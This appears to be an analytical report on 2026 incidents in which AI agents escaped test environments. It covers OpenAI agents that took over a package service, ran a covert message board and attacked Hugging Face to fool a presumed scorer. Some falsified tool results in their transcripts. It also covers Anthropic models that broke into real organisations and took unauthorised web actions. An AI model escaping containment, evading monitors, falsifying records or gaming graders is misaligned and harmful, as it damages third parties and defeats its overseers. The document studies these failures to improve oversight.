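A few large companies could also gain a lot of power. A handful of compute providers dominate the market, so asking them to monitor their customers would mean monitoring much of society. If banks and other important services accepted agents only from certified deployers, people would have to use those deployers even if the deployers kept excessive logs or served some languages badly. Chan and colleagues suggest free, open-source identifiers for people who run their own agents, similar to the free certificates that Let's Encrypt issues to websites. They would also limit the certification requirement to high-risk services, such as scientific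 platforms that handle pathogens.

Making identifiers easy to get weakens them as a safeguard, because a malicious operator can get one too. Operators can also strip identifying information from an agent's output or run the agent on a private machine. Identifiers will therefore be most useful for honest operators whose agents malfunction or follow somebody else's instructions. That would still be valuable, since these operators generally want to know when this happens and can stop the agent.

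A company can keep unregistered agents out of its own database without identifying each one if the database accepts only task-scoped credentials. A similar rule for public websites, email and telephones would exclude many of the people they are meant to serve.

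## What the 2026 escapes from test environments show

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 started in a test environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI had them get software through one internal service, which is close to what supporters of a single inspection point recommend. The company's security tools raised alarms in the weeks before the break-in, and the agents wrote down much of what they were planning. The incident therefore tests all three views of oversight.

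Two detailed accounts appeared in August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to July and the company's response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates and could redact private information, but METR says that no unmarked redaction mattered to its conclusions. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the evidence on those comes only from OpenAI.

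### How a package service became a way out

Agents in training and testing often need to install software. OpenAI did not want them to contact public registries, so it ran an internal package service using Artifactory, a JFrog product. The agents could reach this service, which had access to the internet.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file its environment could not supply. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note in the package service asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same credential, which let them write to the service without breaking anything. They were communicating by the shared-storage route on Lampson's 1973 list.

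By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and on 26 June other agents gained administrator rights over the service. In early July, OpenAI withdrew the shared credential and rebuilt the service, which erased the notes. Less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached the internet through the service again, and later that day they started a new message board. Withdrawing the credential did not prevent this, since, according to METR, agents could post on the new board with the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

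About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used the main board in July, and they sent over 70,000 messages and files. They split files into many pieces, so the board gained more than a million entries by the end of 13 July, or roughly 150 a minute. A simple count of new entries could have revealed this channel, whereas covert channel theory is mostly about channels that leak information slowly.

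Many of these agents could not complete their tasks, which came from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out what the correct answers would be, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by the wrong method.

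METR believes OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and stopped. Instead, hundreds of them worked on fooling a monitor that did not exist. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on a search for solutions. The two motives overlapped heavily. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, METR found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records.

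About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (programs that process datasets), collected credentials for its internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped running early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI does not attribute either event to its own monitoring.

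### What each layer noticed

| Date in 2026 | Who or what noticed | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to the test and found the message board, but advised that the run need not stop |
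| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring, after the package service failed under heavy use | Administrator-level takeover of the service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Intrusion into its production systems | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Unusual identity-related requests | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

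The first breach of Hugging Face came two weeks after the June alert, and OpenAI's next alert came eight days after that breach. OpenAI's chronology lists no alerts between 5 and 19 July, when the message board was busiest.

The 19 July alert came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not from the attack on Hugging Face. People investigating those attacks found Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected.

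The delay on 19 July also mattered because agents had read 956 secrets from a store in OpenAI's cloud environment before staff began stopping the tests. These included credentials for the sensors of the security monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

### Missing coverage, a captured checkpoint and unheeded warnings

The table combines three different failures, and fixing one would not have fixed the others.

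One problem was missing coverage. OpenAI had monitored agents' reasoning for some time, but it had concentrated on internal coding rather than research workloads such as training and testing. The company said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside its monitoring. That could be accurate even though the agents on the message board had no reasoning monitor, because they were doing research work, which the figure didn't include.

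The package service failed as a checkpoint because the agents took it over. It then carried the traffic it was supposed to block, and agents could create administrator accounts on it. Another monitor that relied on the service's own records would have had the same weakness. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages it studied, but could not rule it out because the agents had enough access by 19 July to make this feasible.

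On 9 July, OpenAI's separate outbound network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet. The agent then went through the package service, which those controls allowed.

The third failure was in the response to warnings. On 27 June, staff knew which test was responsible and that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network, but they let the run continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know a week later that the message board existed, or understand why communication between agents mattered.

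The response on 5 July was much stronger, but it treated the problem mainly as a flaw in the package service. OpenAI closed the flaw, reported it to JFrog, and restarted the tests with agents that still had impossible tasks and still tended to look for ways around them. Those agents found another flaw. Stopping the single run in June might not have prevented this either, unless OpenAI had also changed later runs. The company accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

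### Whether the agents falsified their own records

OpenAI and METR seem to disagree about whether investigators can trust the transcripts. OpenAI says that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, but that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

METR found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of the transcripts it reviewed, or about 7%. The falsified parts showed commands or results that differed from what had happened on the machine. In one case, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests. It found no agent that had used the technique to hide serious misconduct, though it might have missed a subtle case.

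Whether the two statements conflict depends on what OpenAI means by affecting a log. An agent can change an entry after the system has stored it, or it can give the system a false result to store. The accounts agree on changes to stored entries. METR saw agents edit log files on their own machines, but the transcripts came from a different source and did not change. METR found no case of an agent successfully rewriting an earlier part of its transcript.

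The 7% consists of results that were already false when the logging system received them, and the system stored them correctly. If OpenAI means only that nobody altered the stored logs, its statement is consistent with METR's finding. If it means that its monitors had an accurate account of every tool call, METR's finding contradicts it, unless those monitors use a source other than the transcripts METR received. The examples in OpenAI's report are of other kinds of tampering, so it may not have had these cases in mind. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and OpenAI does not discuss the 7%.

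METR's transcripts came mainly from agents that had used the message board, where the tools for falsifying results were circulating, so the figure does not apply to OpenAI's agents in general.

The finding is still a problem for any monitor at the model interface, because such a monitor depends on what the harness reports back. The agents' preparations remained visible in the transcripts, and the agents did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. A monitor that read a whole session could detect that later results were unreliable, but one that sampled a few late tool calls might miss this. A record made outside the part of the machine the agent controls would be a stronger check.

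METR's own analysis had a related weakness because it had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, much as Anthropic's offline monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation.

### OpenAI's changes and its claim in hindsight

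On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Five days later, the company stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. Its longer-term changes draw on all three views of oversight:

- OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system, except for a cached service that some tasks need. Two independent layers of network controls enforce this.
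- It is isolating, restricting or replacing shared services, so that they do not offer a less protected route out.
- It is installing more host sensors, along with decoys that raise an alert if an agent touches them.
- It is extending reasoning monitors to training and testing, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

OpenAI has also changed the default response to its most serious alerts. These now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued because nobody had decided that it should stop. OpenAI is also working on ending tests automatically when nobody answers a page, and on a protocol that specifies who may stop a run. These changes to how the company responds to alerts seem as important as the new monitors, though some are unfinished.

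OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI makes this claim in hindsight, having expanded the monitor after studying the incident. It reports no false alarm rate and no result for an incident the developers had not seen.

The claim is still plausible, because the agents were so open about what they were doing. One wrote that it had found "a covert mailbox among agents". A day's warning would also have been valuable, since the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. But staff would have had to respond to the alert, and false alarms could make this harder. If 20,000 agents were running and the monitor raised a false alarm for one in 1,000 of them, staff would have 20 needless investigations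 and half an hour to finish each one.

### Anthropic's open connections and the missed batch

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic started searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

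These models could reach the internet without escaping, because a misconfiguration had left their test environments connected to it. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access.

| Model | What it cost | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Credentials from a real company, and access to a database with several hundred rows of its data | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular |
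| Claude Mythos 5 | A malicious package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure | The package registry's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | Unauthorised access to a company's application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | The model itself concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

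The earliest of these cases dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations when it published its account, and neither had detected the activity.

The review also missed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic found this only in August, while collecting transcripts for a separate investigation by METR. The first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a batch of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. A much wider search later found no other case as serious.

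The review of 141,006 runs included only those in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, and the missing batch was not on that list. A coverage figure has the same problem when its denominator is incomplete. Anthropic found the error because an outside investigator needed the records. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which may help METR find other gaps.

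In July, Anthropic stressed that its cases differed from OpenAI's because its models had used an open connection and no novel flaw. By the end of August, it was more self-critical and said it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had also found that models had used other misconfigurations in its internal tests, though none had led to a compromise outside the test environment.

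Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, and to have the model try to break out first under close supervision. It also asks them to check that each task has a solution, and to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). In these cases the description was false, and it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated ones.

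### Unauthorised actions without an escape

A boundary can work as intended and still allow unauthorised actions. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken such actions on the live internet during the institute's security tests. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the model did not escape its sandbox, and the institute found no resulting harm.

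The environment was not meant to be sealed, so checking whether it was sealed would not have helped. A person or an automated system would have had to compare each request with the actions that were within the scope of the test.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of milder behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than the earlier incidents.

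IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, in which it claimed to recall seeing someone who matched a description. An egress proxy would have recorded this as an ordinary visit to a legitimate public website. It could have stopped the tip only by blocking the site or inspecting the form.

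Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This closes the route for those tests but makes them less realistic for a model that will use the web after release.

### What each view can claim

Supporters of a single inspection point can cite Anthropic's four cases as evidence. Each model used a connection that should have been closed, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A simple test of the connection would have taken very little effort.

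The OpenAI case is much worse for this view. The package service was a reasonable exception to the block on internet traffic, but it failed the condition that nobody can take over the gateway. Supporters can reply that it was never a proper security gateway, since METR notes that it was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. This is fair, but a purpose-built gateway would face the same agents, which found several previously unknown flaws in this product within weeks.

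The escapes give mixed support for authorising each action. A separate, read-only credential for each task would have made it harder for the agents to write their first notes and easier for OpenAI to tell which run did what. But the second message board needed only permission to install packages, so narrower credentials would not have prevented it.

At Hugging Face, agents started with valid credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. Credentials that expired at the end of a task would probably have been useless by the time the agents used them. But the agents also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems to go beyond what the credentials allowed, and a check at the resource offers little protection once an attacker can bypass it. Resource owners did better at detecting attacks than at preventing them. Hugging Face noticed the attack and ended it, and the package registry removed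 Mythos 5's package, although other victims noticed nothing.

Monitoring the machine and the agents' reasoning has the best detection record, because OpenAI's security monitoring tool produced both the June and 19 July alerts. METR found in the agents' reasoning that they often recognised the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." They reasoned openly about evading automated checks but seldom about hiding from people. Across all the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

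This openness may depend on how OpenAI trains its models. METR suggests the agents may have been unconcerned about their reasoning because the company tries not to train on it. In June, staff also knew about the problem but let the run continue, so detection achieved little.

### Tests with safeguards off and ordinary use

OpenAI ran its tests without the safety classifiers, standing instructions and tool-call reviewer that it uses in its products. About 95% of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

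In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. The tool-call reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it was tried on. These preliminary results come from OpenAI itself, but they suggest such attacks would be much rarer in ordinary use.

A hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. As a rough illustration, a hundredth of the 1,200 agents on the message board is 12, and a single agent started the board.

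Anthropic also thinks its cases are unlikely to recur in ordinary use, because customers do not normally tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It built simulated versions of the incidents to test this behaviour further. In one based on the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% is a poor guide to what they would do to a real system.

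Some of the conditions behind these incidents are common outside security tests. Customers also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, broken tools, and a lot of time to keep trying. Anthropic's October report includes cases from internal use as well as evaluations, so milder forms of the behaviour also occur outside tests.

The failures of oversight depended even less on the missing safeguards. OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue, and Anthropic's search skipped a batch of transcripts. Turning off the models' cyber classifiers caused neither mistake, and a company could make either one with agents that had every safeguard on.
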